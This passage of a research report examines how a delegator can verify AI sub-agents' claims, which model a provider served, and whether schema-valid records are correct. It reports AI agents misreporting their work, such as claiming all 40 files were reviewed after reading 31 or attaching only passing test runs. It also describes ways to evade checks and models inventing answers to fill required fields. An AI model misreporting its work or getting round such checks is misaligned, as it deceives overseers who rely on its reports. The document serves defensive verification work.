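| A2A, with or without signed Agent Cards | 192 | 265 | 90 | 50 | 712 |
| uAgents | 192 | 265 | 90 | 40 | 702 |
| RFC 9421 with replay checks | 192 | 265 | 90 | 20 | 682 |
| SCITT receipts | 182 | 113 | 90 | 50 | 550 |
| Verifiable Intent | 146 | 208 | 26 | 36 | 509 |
| AP2 | 146 | 208 | 21 | 36 | 504 |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In A2A, an agent publishes an *Agent Card*, which gives its skills and web address, and version 1.0 specifies how to sign the card. Signing protects against someone who copies a trusted agent's card and changes the address. Ghumare (2026), in the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, stresses that the delegator must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. The signature doesn't cover messages, so it detects none of the false claims.

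Signatures in the uAgents protocol, from the company Fetch.ai, and in RFC 9421, an internet standard for signing web requests, do cover the message, but neither protocol stops a sender from signing a false claim. They mainly help with delivery problems, such as resent messages. In the version that Ghosh modelled, RFC 9421 catches 30 of the 50 resent messages by rejecting any that are too old, are addressed to someone else, or have a nonce already on the receiver's list. The messages it misses include ten that arrive after the receiver has restarted and lost that list. Proof-Carrying Messages avoids this by refusing anything signed before the current list began.

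SCITT, the standard for logging signed statements, comes closer because it requires evidence that a record is in a trusted log. It catches 162 false claims, including those that rely on altered records or on proofs from another log. But a sender can claim that the tests passed and attach the genuine record of a failed run. The SCITT check succeeds because the record is in the log, and SCITT has no rule for comparing the record with the claim. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that registration proves only who produced a statement, and that issuers may register only some of their statements.

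AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent are payment protocols that use *mandates*, signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment, and both can serve as evidence in a dispute. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, describes AP2 as coordinating agents, merchants, wallets and payment providers around what the user authorised. Both protocols catch most of the false claims of authority but none of the 450 lies about tests, websites and files, because mandates don't cover that kind of work.

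A receiver that applies AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together, and accepts only claims that all three accept, still accepts 365 of the 712 false claims. Each protocol checks who signed something or whether it is in a log, but none ties a claim to a record that someone other than the sender wrote.

The percentages are a poor basis for ranking these protocols. Ghosh designed both the benchmark and the winning protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages, and added the rivals only after seeing that protocol's results. Ghosh modeled the rivals from their published specifications instead of running their software. The benchmark covers only grants and the four kinds of claim that Ghosh's protocol can check, and AP2 was never meant to verify test runs.

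The published comparison overstates AP2's performance on lies about approvals. Its model of AP2 rejected 63 of these lies only because the benchmark lacked some values that AP2 needs. Ghosh's best estimate of an accurate count is 553 accepted lies instead of 504. The reasons for the misses are more convincing than the counts, because anyone can confirm from the specifications that a signed Agent Card does not cover messages and that a mandate contains nothing about tests.

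A2A also has security flaws, which are separate from these gaps. *A2ABreak* (2026) analysed the A2A specification as a system of 37 states and 76 transitions and found eleven vulnerabilities, which the researchers are working with A2A's steering committee to address. Fixing all eleven would still leave the delegator with no evidence that the tests passed beyond the sub-agent's own claim.

### When a true record goes out of date

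Suppose the sub-agent's tests pass at 14:00. It then changes file 17, the tests fail at 14:20, and it sends the payments company the record from 14:00.

The receiver can take some precautions under the present version. It can refuse evidence that is more than a few minutes old. This age limit has to apply to the oldest record, because otherwise a sender could meet it by attaching a recent, irrelevant one. If the company knows when the code last changed, it can refuse any test result from before that time. For a claim about a file, it can hash its copy and compare the result with the hash in the claim, which is the only one of these checks that completely rules out a later change.

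Ghosh has designed two further remedies for a later version but has not tested them. In one, the signer would add the hash of the latest record in the sub-agent's session to each message, and the sub-agent would have to attach every record from the test run through that one. Since each record contains the hash of the one before, the sub-agent couldn't leave out the failure at 14:20. Each attached record would add about a kilobyte. The records cover only that session, so they wouldn't show a colleague's edit to file 17 from another computer.

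The other remedy ties the test result to a version of the code. The sub-agent names a version, and the executor copies it into a fresh directory that the sub-agent can't write to, runs the tests there and records the version's identifier. Before release, the payments company compares this identifier with the identifier of the code it is shipping. If they differ, the tests were run on different code, whoever made the change. The fresh directory is necessary because version-control software can be told to ignore certain files. A sub-agent could leave an ignored settings file in its own directory and change the test results without changing the identifier.

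The second design seems better for code, because the company cares about the version it will release and has little use for a history of the sub-agent's earlier work. But if a test suite finishes in two minutes, running it again just before release is simpler than either design. Attached records are more useful for events that the delegator can't repeat quickly or at all, such as an overnight test run or Alice's approval of a refund.

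### What the delegator still has to trust

Under this protocol, the delegator has to trust the signer and the executor instead of the sub-agent. The security proofs assume that both are honest. Anyone who obtains the signer's key can forge messages, grants and log records, because the same key signs all three. Independent witnesses can also sign the log's root, which makes a forged history harder to pass off as real, but they don't sign messages or grants.

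If the payments company runs these programs, a dishonest review firm can't invent a test run. If the review firm runs them, the evidence protects the company only against a careless or hijacked sub-agent, as with NabaOS. A company that can't run them itself would need a third party that both sides trust to do it.

The executor can also mislead the checker by accident. The software uses the tool's name to decide what kind of call a record describes. If an executor recorded a web request under the name of a command-line tool, a successful request could count as a passed test. The specification forbids such names, but a receiver can't tell from the message whether the operator obeyed.

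The experiments are only a limited test of the protocol, because they ran on one computer, with the signer and the executor in the same process and no connection to outside companies. The proofs and the benchmark cover the checking software but not the separation between the agent and the signer, which depends on how each operator sets up its machines.

The sub-agent chooses which records to attach, so the evidence can show that it took an action but can't rule out others. If a test suite fails at random half the time, the sub-agent can run it until it passes and attach only the passing run. Neither of Ghosh's planned remedies would reveal the earlier failures. A company that runs the signer can search the complete log for actions the sub-agent left out, but it will find only those that went through the signer or that a network monitor reported.

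The protocol currently covers only half of the report on the 40-file review. Its four types of claim are that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a website, and that it wrote a file. None is about reading, so an agent can attach proof to "tests pass", but "all 40 files reviewed" remains free text. A fifth type, for reading, would need an exact rule for what counts as reading a file. The choice would matter because agents in OverclaimBench touched every file in many more runs than those in which they read every line.

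## Showing that the promised model produced the output

Suppose the review firm bills the payments company for a strong, expensive model and buys access from a *provider*, a company that runs models on its own hardware and sends back text. If the provider serves a cheaper model without saying so, the tool-call receipts and logged test runs look exactly the same as they would with the promised model.

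A provider can also save money by *quantizing* a model instead of swapping it for another. This means storing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer bits each, for example 4 instead of 16. The model then needs less memory, but its answers may get worse. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an earlier audit of 31 commercial services offering Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta publishes. The output of 11 services was statistically incompatible with the published weights.

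Honest providers also have a use for these checks, because some degradation is accidental. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens and had gone unnoticed for weeks. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), users sometimes got Thai or Chinese characters in reply to English prompts.

### Why running the model again does not settle the question

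Re-execution, which means running the promised model on the same prompt and comparing the two texts, fails as a check even when the provider is honest, partly because the output involves chance. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score, and the provider's software picks one at random, favouring high scores. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance matters. At zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

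Even at temperature zero, two honest runs can differ. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions affects the last digits:

```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6
```

The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the chip, the software and how many other customers' requests the provider is handling at that moment. The effect is usually tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then builds on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different replies.

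Special software can keep operations in a fixed order, so that the same model on the same hardware always gives the same output. A client with an identical setup could then rerun the model and compare texts, but few clients can exactly match their provider's hardware and software.

### Token-DiFR: comparing each token with a trusted run

Token-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues published in November 2025, removes the chance and tolerates the rounding. It works as follows:

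1. The client and the provider agree on the model, its numerical precision, the sampling settings and a *seed*, a number from which both can generate the same random numbers.
2. At each position, the provider's software adds random noise from the seed to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Most software for running models already works this way.
3. The client feeds the prompt and the finished reply into a trusted copy of the model. Since the reply already exists, the copy can process every position at once, often three to five times faster than writing the text.
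4. The client adds the same noise to its own scores and finds the token it would have picked at each position.
5. The divergence at that position is the total for the client's token minus the total for the provider's token.
6. The client averages the divergence over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest runs.

With invented numbers and a temperature of 1, one position might look like this:

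```
token       score   noise   total   divergence if the provider sent it
"bug"        4.8     0.9     5.7     0
"defect"     5.0     0.2     5.2     0.5
"error"      3.0     0.1     3.1     2.6
```

Rounding could easily change the choice between tokens with totals of 5.70 and 5.69, but hardly ever between tokens with totals of 5.7 and 3.1. One changed token doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison, because the client's copy always continues from the text the provider sent.

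More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest, and often more than 95% still matched when the setup was slightly wrong. The method needs a lot of text because nearly all the evidence comes from a few tokens in every hundred.

A simpler test, which needs no seed, measures how likely the whole reply is under the trusted model. But a dishonest provider can adjust the temperature of a quantized model until its replies are as likely, on average, as those of the real model. The simpler test did little better than chance at detecting this, while Token-DiFR still worked.

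### How much text the check needs

The tests covered three models, with about a million tokens for each setup. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. The scores count only thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest samples, and on this scale 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cache is the model's stored record of the text so far, which a provider can also compress.

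| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights cut to 4 bits | Cache cut to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The paper's headline result, a score above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, uses a more lenient measure that also counts thresholds with many false alarms. A client that doesn't want to accuse honest providers should plan on about 1,000 tokens, only a page or two of text. It may need somewhat more if they all come from a single reply, because the researchers drew their tokens at random from many replies.

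The method did not detect the small temperature change even with 10,000 tokens. The honest runs in this test came from two kinds of GPU, and the differences between the GPUs hid the change. When the client used the same GPU and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

The client also has to specify which software runs the model, because a provider that used a different package in good faith could look about as suspicious as one that had compressed the model. The researchers ran the same Qwen model at full precision in a second widely used software package. Leaving aside tokens that the sampling settings should have excluded, the average divergence was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit version. The researchers left this package out of their main baseline.

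Token-DiFR requires the model's weights, so customers of closed models such as Claude or GPT can't use it, though the companies that own those models can use it internally. The provider must also accept a seed from the client and reveal how it samples. The researchers did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject.

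### Five Llama providers

At temperature zero there is no random choice to reproduce, so a client can run the check without the provider's help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues ran it on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each company 2,000 prompts, collected about half a million tokens from each, and compared the divergence with what they measured for their own full-precision and quantized copies of the model.

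Groq's score was close to that of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's was close to that of the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. But Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format, with an older built-in instruction to the model, which probably explains much of their divergence. A high score therefore shows that a provider's setup differs from the client's reference but doesn't identify the cause.

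A dishonest provider could also pass the check by serving the full model only for requests at temperature zero. To catch this, the client has to check its ordinary requests, which again requires a seed.

### Evidence from inside the model

A provider can supply more evidence per token by sending some of the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. In TOPLOC, an earlier scheme, the provider encodes the 128 largest activations from the last layer, with their positions, in a compact fingerprint. A client with the same model recomputes the activations and compares them with the fingerprint.

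Karvonen and colleagues propose a variant called Activation-DiFR. A model may have several thousand activations per token in that layer, so both sides multiply them by the same random matrix. This reduces them to a handful of numbers while roughly preserving the distance between any two sets of activations. On the strict measure in the table above, Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with a score of 0.985 from two tokens and 1.000 from four.

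Activation-DiFR also needs less data than TOPLOC. To detect a compressed cache with a score of 0.999, Activation-DiFR needed 0.31 bytes per token for Llama 3.1 8B, while TOPLOC needed 0.63. For the Qwen model, with different GPUs on each side, they needed 7.25 and 32 bytes per token. Even 32 bytes per token adds only 32 kilobytes to a 1,000-token reply, so the difference matters mainly to a provider that stores fingerprints for all its traffic.

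Both schemes show that the promised model would produce these activations given this text, but not that the model generated the text, a gap that Token-DiFR closes. A provider could generate the reply with a cheap model, run the promised model over it once, and send a perfect fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the provider has no financial motive to do this, since it still has to run the expensive model. But they also say that processing a finished text is several times faster than generating it, so the cheat may still save money.

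### Commitments the client can check without a GPU

In all these schemes, the client has to run the model itself. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *TensorCommitments* by using a *commitment*, a short value that fixes a large set of numbers without revealing them, much as a Merkle root fixes a log. The provider commits to the activations from the run and sends the commitment with the reply. The client then picks layers, and the provider reveals values from those layers with proofs that the values match the commitment. With Llama 2, this added 0.97% to the provider's running time, and the client's check took 0.12% as long as the run.

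The client has to trust whoever set up the system not to have kept the secret used to generate the public parameters. More fundamentally, a valid proof shows only that the provider revealed the numbers it had committed to. Baser and colleagues write that such checks "do not establish provenance". Whether the numbers came from the promised model is a statistical judgement, and its reliability depends on which layers the client examines.

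*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. Committing to a run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to prove the whole run with zkLLM, a system from 2024. The client then checks a sample of the activations and weights, which takes about 12 milliseconds. A provider who alters something outside the sample can go undetected, at least until the client has checked enough replies.

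### Zero-knowledge proofs of the whole computation

A zero-knowledge proof can cover every step of the model's computation. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights and attaches to each reply a proof that those weights produced it from the given prompt. The client can check the proof without the weights or a GPU.

Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that a system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. FlashProve, which Anthropic released on November 2, 2026, does the same in about nine seconds on one GPU. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another fast system from the same month, and *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes one that covers an agent's whole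 transcript.

| System | Model | Length of text in the test | Tokens proved per second | Time to check a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 1,024 tokens | 110 | 17–21 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 44 | 19 seconds |
| zkAgent | GPT-2, a small model from 2019 | 512 tokens | 2.5 | 0.42 seconds |

The hardware and models differ, so the speeds can't be used to rank the systems. The startup Attestable has reported 53 to 77 tokens per second for its system but has not published the code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes those figures as alpha results on a single GPU, with a limit of 16,000 tokens.

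Proving a reply still takes far more computation than generating it. FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model in its own software, and Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. That is not much for a code review, and the length limits are a greater obstacle. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens would allow roughly a hundred lines of code.

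By default, FlashProve checks a single token of the reply. An option covers the whole reply but applies a looser test to each token, and Solberg notes that a reply the provider had cut short would still pass. Sable proves every token, including the random choices and the decision to stop. It also requires the client to see the full input, so a provider can't add hidden instructions. FlashProve keeps the model's weights secret, but Sable's proofs reveal small parts of them, and after about 19,000 proofs someone could reconstruct the model. Sable therefore suits only open-weight models.

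Both avoid the rounding problem by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, but this version doesn't always give the same answers as the original. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies from the Llama model matched FlashProve's version at every position. In Sable, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. On two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, the whole-number versions of Qwen3 scored within two points of the originals. To offer proofs, a provider therefore has to replace the model it serves with the whole-number version, and an evaluation of the original may not fully apply to that version.

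zkAgent comes closest to what a delegator needs. A provider that hosts both the model and its tools could invent a tool result to steer the agent. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues tie each result to a web-session proof or to a proof that a program ran correctly. They report proving a complete run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds and checking the proof in 0.28.

### Protected hardware

In *hardware attestation*, the manufacturer builds a secret key into a processor, and the processor uses it to sign a hash of the software it has loaded. The client compares that hash with the hash of software it has approved. That software must in turn check the hash of the model's weights. The model runs at close to its normal speed, and the method works for closed models because the weights stay hidden. Confidentiality is a large part of the method's appeal. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via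 Trusted Virtual Machines* presents tools for protecting both its model weights and its users' data.

The client has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to attack. Researchers have published attacks in which someone with physical access to a server extracts secrets from its protected hardware. The provider being checked has physical access to all its servers, so it could steal a signing key this way and attest to software that never ran. Attestation also doesn't reveal faults in the approved software. A sampling bug like Anthropic's would pass if the client had approved the version that contained it.

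### When the client sees only text

Many clients have to check a model without its weights, the seed or the provider's cooperation. Bruckner showed in July 2026 that one-word answers are enough to distinguish many models, because language models are bad at choosing at random. When asked repeatedly for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

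The test consists of ten such questions in four languages, including requests for a random colour, animal or coin flip. The client first collects answers from a source it trusts, such as the developer's own service, and then from the service it wants to check. It compares how often each answer occurs in the two sets and accepts the service if the average difference is below a threshold.

With all 40 combinations of question and language, a threshold set to make the two error rates equal rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of wrong ones. With eight combinations, or about 120 queries, both rates were 10.6%. Collecting answers from all 165 models in the study cost $34.44.

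At these error rates, the test is useful for deciding which services to examine more closely. The same model answers somewhat differently at different providers. Among 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model, ten differed by more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models did. Writer's Palmyra X5, which the company markets as its own model, was as close to an open-weight Qwen model as two samples from one model typically are to each other. The match alone does not show why the two are so similar, and Bruckner presents such findings as statistical anomalies, not accusations.

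The error rates come from comparing different models. Bruckner expects the method to detect quantization too, but did not test it on models known to be quantized. The study also left out models that always reason before they answer, which may include the one a client is paying extra for. A provider that recognises the test questions can send them to the promised model and all other requests to a cheaper one. Rewording the questions should make that harder, but nobody has yet measured how well the test works with reworded questions.

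### The right model can send a false report

Suppose an honest provider runs exactly the model the review firm paid for, but the model reads only 31 of 40 files and writes "all 40 files reviewed". Token-DiFR would measure a divergence of about zero for that sentence, because the trusted copy would have written it too. A zero-knowledge proof that the model produced the sentence would also verify, as would the hardware attestation. Basu's objection to zero-knowledge proofs therefore applies to every method here, since none of them can show that what the model wrote is true.

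Nothing suggests that anyone had swapped the models in OverclaimBench, so perfect proofs of inference would have verified its misleading reports too.

The proofs also don't detect a hijacked sub-agent. An instruction planted in a source file is part of the model's input, so a model that obeys it has still computed its output correctly. Nor do the proofs detect shortcuts, such as searching the files for keywords when the task called for reading them, because the promised model still produced the output.

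To run Token-DiFR or verify a Sable proof, the client needs the exact input to the model. It can also search that input for each file's unique lines, as with web proofs. This search, not the Token-DiFR or Sable check, identifies the nine missing files, and it covers only the runs that the firm submits.

### When the guarantee is worth its price

Which method is practical depends largely on what the provider will do:

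| Method | What the provider must do | What the client needs | What the client relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Accept a seed and reveal how it samples | The weights and a GPU | Its own copy of the model |
| TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR | Send a fingerprint with the text | The weights and a GPU | Its own copy, and the provider's word that the model chose the text |
| TensorCommitments | Commit to activations and answer challenges | An ordinary computer | The initial setup and the choice of layers |
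| FlashProve, Sable | Serve a whole-number model and compute the proofs | Under a minute of processor time per proof | The cryptography and the published commitment to the weights |
| Hardware attestation | Run the model on protected hardware | Hashes of the approved software | The manufacturer and the chip |
| One-word answers | Nothing | A few hundred short queries | A trusted source of the same model |

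A delegator that runs open-weight models on its own machines gains little from any of these methods, except perhaps an early warning of bugs. They are much more useful when the delegator buys from an outside provider, and most useful in a market where strangers sell computing time. A seller there may have no reputation to lose, and every request it serves with a smaller model adds to its profit.

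For open-weight models, random spot checks with Token-DiFR seem the best value. Generating text costs a few dollars per million tokens, so once a trusted copy is running, checking 10,000 tokens costs a few cents at most. Spot checks work against a provider that substitutes a model to save money, because it has to do so often. They are poor protection against someone who tampers with one important reply, and a proof for every reply may be worth its cost when that is the risk. If a client has bought the same work from two providers and their results disagree, having a referee re-execute it can cost less than either spot checks or proofs.

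Outside auditors have reason to want proof of which model version is running, because their safety results apply only as long as the developer serves the model they evaluated. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, calls such proof both technically tractable and commercially useful. It adds that developers could use it to guard against tampering by their own staff.

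For the 40-file review, knowing which model ran matters mainly because a stronger model should find more defects. It is much weaker evidence of whether the model read the files. In OverclaimBench, GLM-5.3 and the lighter GLM-5.3-Flash opened every file equally often and misled the user at nearly the same rate. A payments company that paid for GLM-5.3 and received GLM-5.3-Flash would have been cheated, but it would have been just as likely to get a complete review.

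## Ordering agents whose output fits the schema and is wrong

Whichever model does the review, the delegator can decide what form the report takes. Instead of accepting a sentence such as "all 40 files reviewed", it can require a record with named fields that its own software can read. An *output schema* specifies such a record: which fields it must contain, what type of value each one takes and which values are allowed. Most schemas for language models describe JSON, a text format in which every value has a label. A simple report on the file review might look like this:

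```
{"files_reviewed": 40, "tests_passed": true, "defects_found": 2}
```

### How software keeps a model to the schema

A model asked to follow a schema can still break it, for example by adding a friendly sentence before the record. *Constrained decoding* prevents this. The software compiles the schema into rules that track which part of the record the model is writing. At each step, the model scores every possible next token as usual, and the software masks the tokens that would break the format and picks from the rest.

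Suppose the schema requires a whole number for `files_reviewed`, and the model has just written that label. With invented scores, the next step might look like this:

```
next token    score    allowed by the schema
"unknown"      4.1     no
"only"         3.6     no
"40"           3.2     yes
"31"           2.5     yes
```

If the software always takes the highest-scoring token that remains, the report contains 40. The record is valid, but the mask has removed what may have been the start of an honest answer.

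The mask depends only on the schema and the text written so far, not on the files or tool results. A model that opened nothing therefore produces as valid a record as one that read every line, provided it finishes the record before reaching its length limit. If the schema allowed only the number 40, every finished report would contain 40.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured the effect of constrained decoding on five small models across 14 tasks. Depending on the model, 78.6% to 100% of records were valid without constraints, and all were valid with either of two constrained decoding programs. Some of the content improved too. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema called for numbers, and constrained decoding led them to write the correct numbers.

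Other errors remained. One task called for a web search and an email, but the smallest model requested only the search, with or without constraints. The record passed because the schema required at least one tool call. Another model requested both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A review that leaves out file 27 can pass in the same way if the schema requires a list of files but doesn't specify its length.

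### Three hundred restaurant orders

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tests agents that take restaurant orders by turning a customer's sentence into a record that an ordering system could execute. Its benchmark, OrderBench, has a menu of seven items with their sizes, permitted changes, allergens and dietary labels. The 300 orders cover ten kinds of request, such as removing an ingredient, changing only one of two dishes, or ordering something that conflicts with an allergy.

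Every record has a status of "accepted", "needs clarification" or "rejected for safety", so the schema lets the agent decline an order. A program compares each record with the correct one. An accepted order counts as a *semantic success* only if its items, quantities, sizes and changes match exactly and it preserves any allergy or diet the customer mentioned. An *unsafe acceptance* is an accepted order that the agent should have stopped because of an allergy, a diet or an item not on the menu.

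Li ran four open-weight models, with these results when the provider enforced the schema:

| Model | Valid records | Correct status | Semantic success | Unsafe acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 98.7% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 69.7% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 78.0% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 61.0% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

Four of the ten kinds of order should be rejected or answered with a question. A program that accepted everything would therefore get the status right 60% of the time and unsafely accept at least 40% of orders. Gemma did hardly better than that, although its output always fit the schema. Qwen accepted an order from a customer who wanted no dairy but asked for cheese sauce on the fries. When another customer ordered two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado", Qwen put avocado in both.

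Enforcing the schema made little difference to whether orders were right. When Li only described the schema in the prompt, GPT-OSS scored 83.0% and Qwen 31.3%, about the same as with enforcement. For Llama, enforcement raised the share of valid records from 68.7% to 100% and cut unsafe acceptances from 13.3% to 8.3%. Llama's semantic success also rose by 4.3 points, but that could be chance.

The success measure is strict, since an order that leaves out a default size counts as a failure. GPT-OSS nearly always made the right decision about whether to accept an order, so most of its failures concerned details. The orders are synthetic, and Li used one prompt and a tiny menu, so the rates are weak evidence about real restaurants. But a restaurant has a menu and a list of allergens, and a program can check each order against them. Li recommends running this check before executing any order,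 and stopping the order if it fails.

The same pattern appears in tool calls, where the model chooses a function and fills in its arguments. In Luv Verma's tests (*Inference for Reasoning Models*, 2026), enforcing the schema raised valid calls by Qwen3-8B from 84.5% to 100%, but correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already produced valid calls every time, and enforcement left their correct calls at about 55%. When no function suited the request, Mistral still called a function in 54% of cases.

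Enforcing a schema can make answers worse. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B got 80.5% right when the prompt asked for JSON and 55.2% when the software enforced it. Qwen3-8B lost only 1.2 points, so a delegator has to test the effect on the model it uses.

### Larger models, and failures in the other direction

All of these models are small or mid-sized, and larger ones get more values right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, each with a question and a schema for the answer. GPT-5.4 produced valid records 99.3% of the time and got 79.8% of individual values right, but only 46.9% of its records had every value right. The scoring was harsh, with "United States" counted as wrong where the answer key had "American". The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning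 wherever they could.

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) used a more forgiving comparison for names and free text. It tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three related models on company filings, credit agreements, research papers, résumés and sports results. For one of these five document types, 90% of the records were valid but only 12.5% of the fields passed.

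*Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation*, a 2026 study of automated business workflows, found that some generated workflows were stubs that passed the structural check but could not run. Even the strongest model failed to satisfy nearly half of the prompts, as judged by majority vote. Newer models may well do better on all of these tests, but a delegator still couldn't tell from a record's form which values were wrong.

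A record with correct content can also fail the schema. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Amit Verma (2026) asked models for an identifier for each entity in a text, and one entity's name was a street address. A GPT-5.6 model answered `888_7th_avenue`, which was faithful to the name, but the schema required identifiers to begin with a letter.

The study gave nine OpenAI and Anthropic models the schema in the prompt but did not enforce it. Of 3,997 attempts, 28.2% failed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 878 of the 1,126 failures. Its most common fault was wrapping the record in formatting marks. Removing the marks made 48% of the wrapped records valid, and most of the others had a field that was too long. A record with either fault may still have correct content.

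Verma also points out that constrained decoding can't enforce some useful rules, such as requiring a stated count to equal the number of entries in a list. A program has to check those after the model finishes.

### What models write when they have no answer

A required field can itself produce a false report. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, showed 13 models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and asked how people had reacted. Nobody could answer that from the input. The models answered in three formats: ordinary prose, a form in which every field allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, and a form that required an answer in every field. The table shows how often they made up a reaction:

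| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 evidently detected that it had no evidence, and made up an answer only when the form had no place to say so. The last figures for Haiku and Opus were low because both models broke the format, usually to explain in prose why they couldn't fill in the form. Constrained decoding would have forced them to keep to the format.

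Allowing "insufficient evidence" as an answer fully solved the problem for GPT-5.5 but did little for most of the other models. Usman repeated the test with constrained decoding on five open-weight models, with that answer among the permitted values. All five made up a reaction in every trial. They chose "insufficient evidence" only 12 times in about 200 trials, always for how controversial the post was and never for the mood, the themes or the quoted reply.

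The type of field matters too. When asked about a support call that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials, because that field accepted only moods from a fixed list. In the free-text field for a quotation, it wrote that no quote was available. Telling models not to guess helped less than changing the form. When fields were required, the instruction had no effect on four of the six models tested. Guo and colleagues also found that agents hid fewer failures without a fixed answer format.

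*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) provides some evidence from newer models. It describes tests on pairs of problems, one solvable and one made impossible by a flaw. Across five models, changing only the answer schema led to correct handling of both problems in 38 of 45 pairs, compared with 39 when the models received a full warning.

None of this directly tests an agent that has skipped part of its work. Usman expects the same behaviour in code review but tested only social media posts and support calls. A sub-agent that has skipped a file can also go back and open it, an option Usman's models didn't have. Adding "not opened" to a form takes one line of schema, so it is worth doing even if only some models use it.

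### Two forms for the 40-file review

The record that says `files_reviewed: 40` takes no work to fill in, and the delegator has nothing to compare the number with. A better schema asks for an entry for each file, with a status, the file's hash, and one quoted line with its number. Three of the entries might read:

```
file         status        hash         line   quote
parser.py    reviewed      9c1e04...    212    "return total * rate"
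lexer.py     not opened    none         none   none
tax.py       partly read   77ab3f...    31     "if rate > 1:"
```

The delegator's program can now check the report without a language model:

1. Each of the 40 file names appears exactly once, and no other name appears.
2. Every entry marked "reviewed" or "partly read" has a hash, a line number and a quote.
3. The hash equals the one the delegator recorded before handing over the task.
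4. The quoted text is on that line of the file and in none of the other files.
5. The program counts the statuses itself, so the sub-agent never states a total.

The first check catches a missing entry for file 27 and an entry for a file that doesn't exist. A made-up hash will almost never match, as long as the delegator has kept its list of hashes private. A mismatch can also mean the sub-agent worked on a different version of the file. The fourth check catches invented quotations and prevents the sub-agent from quoting the same copyright notice 40 times.

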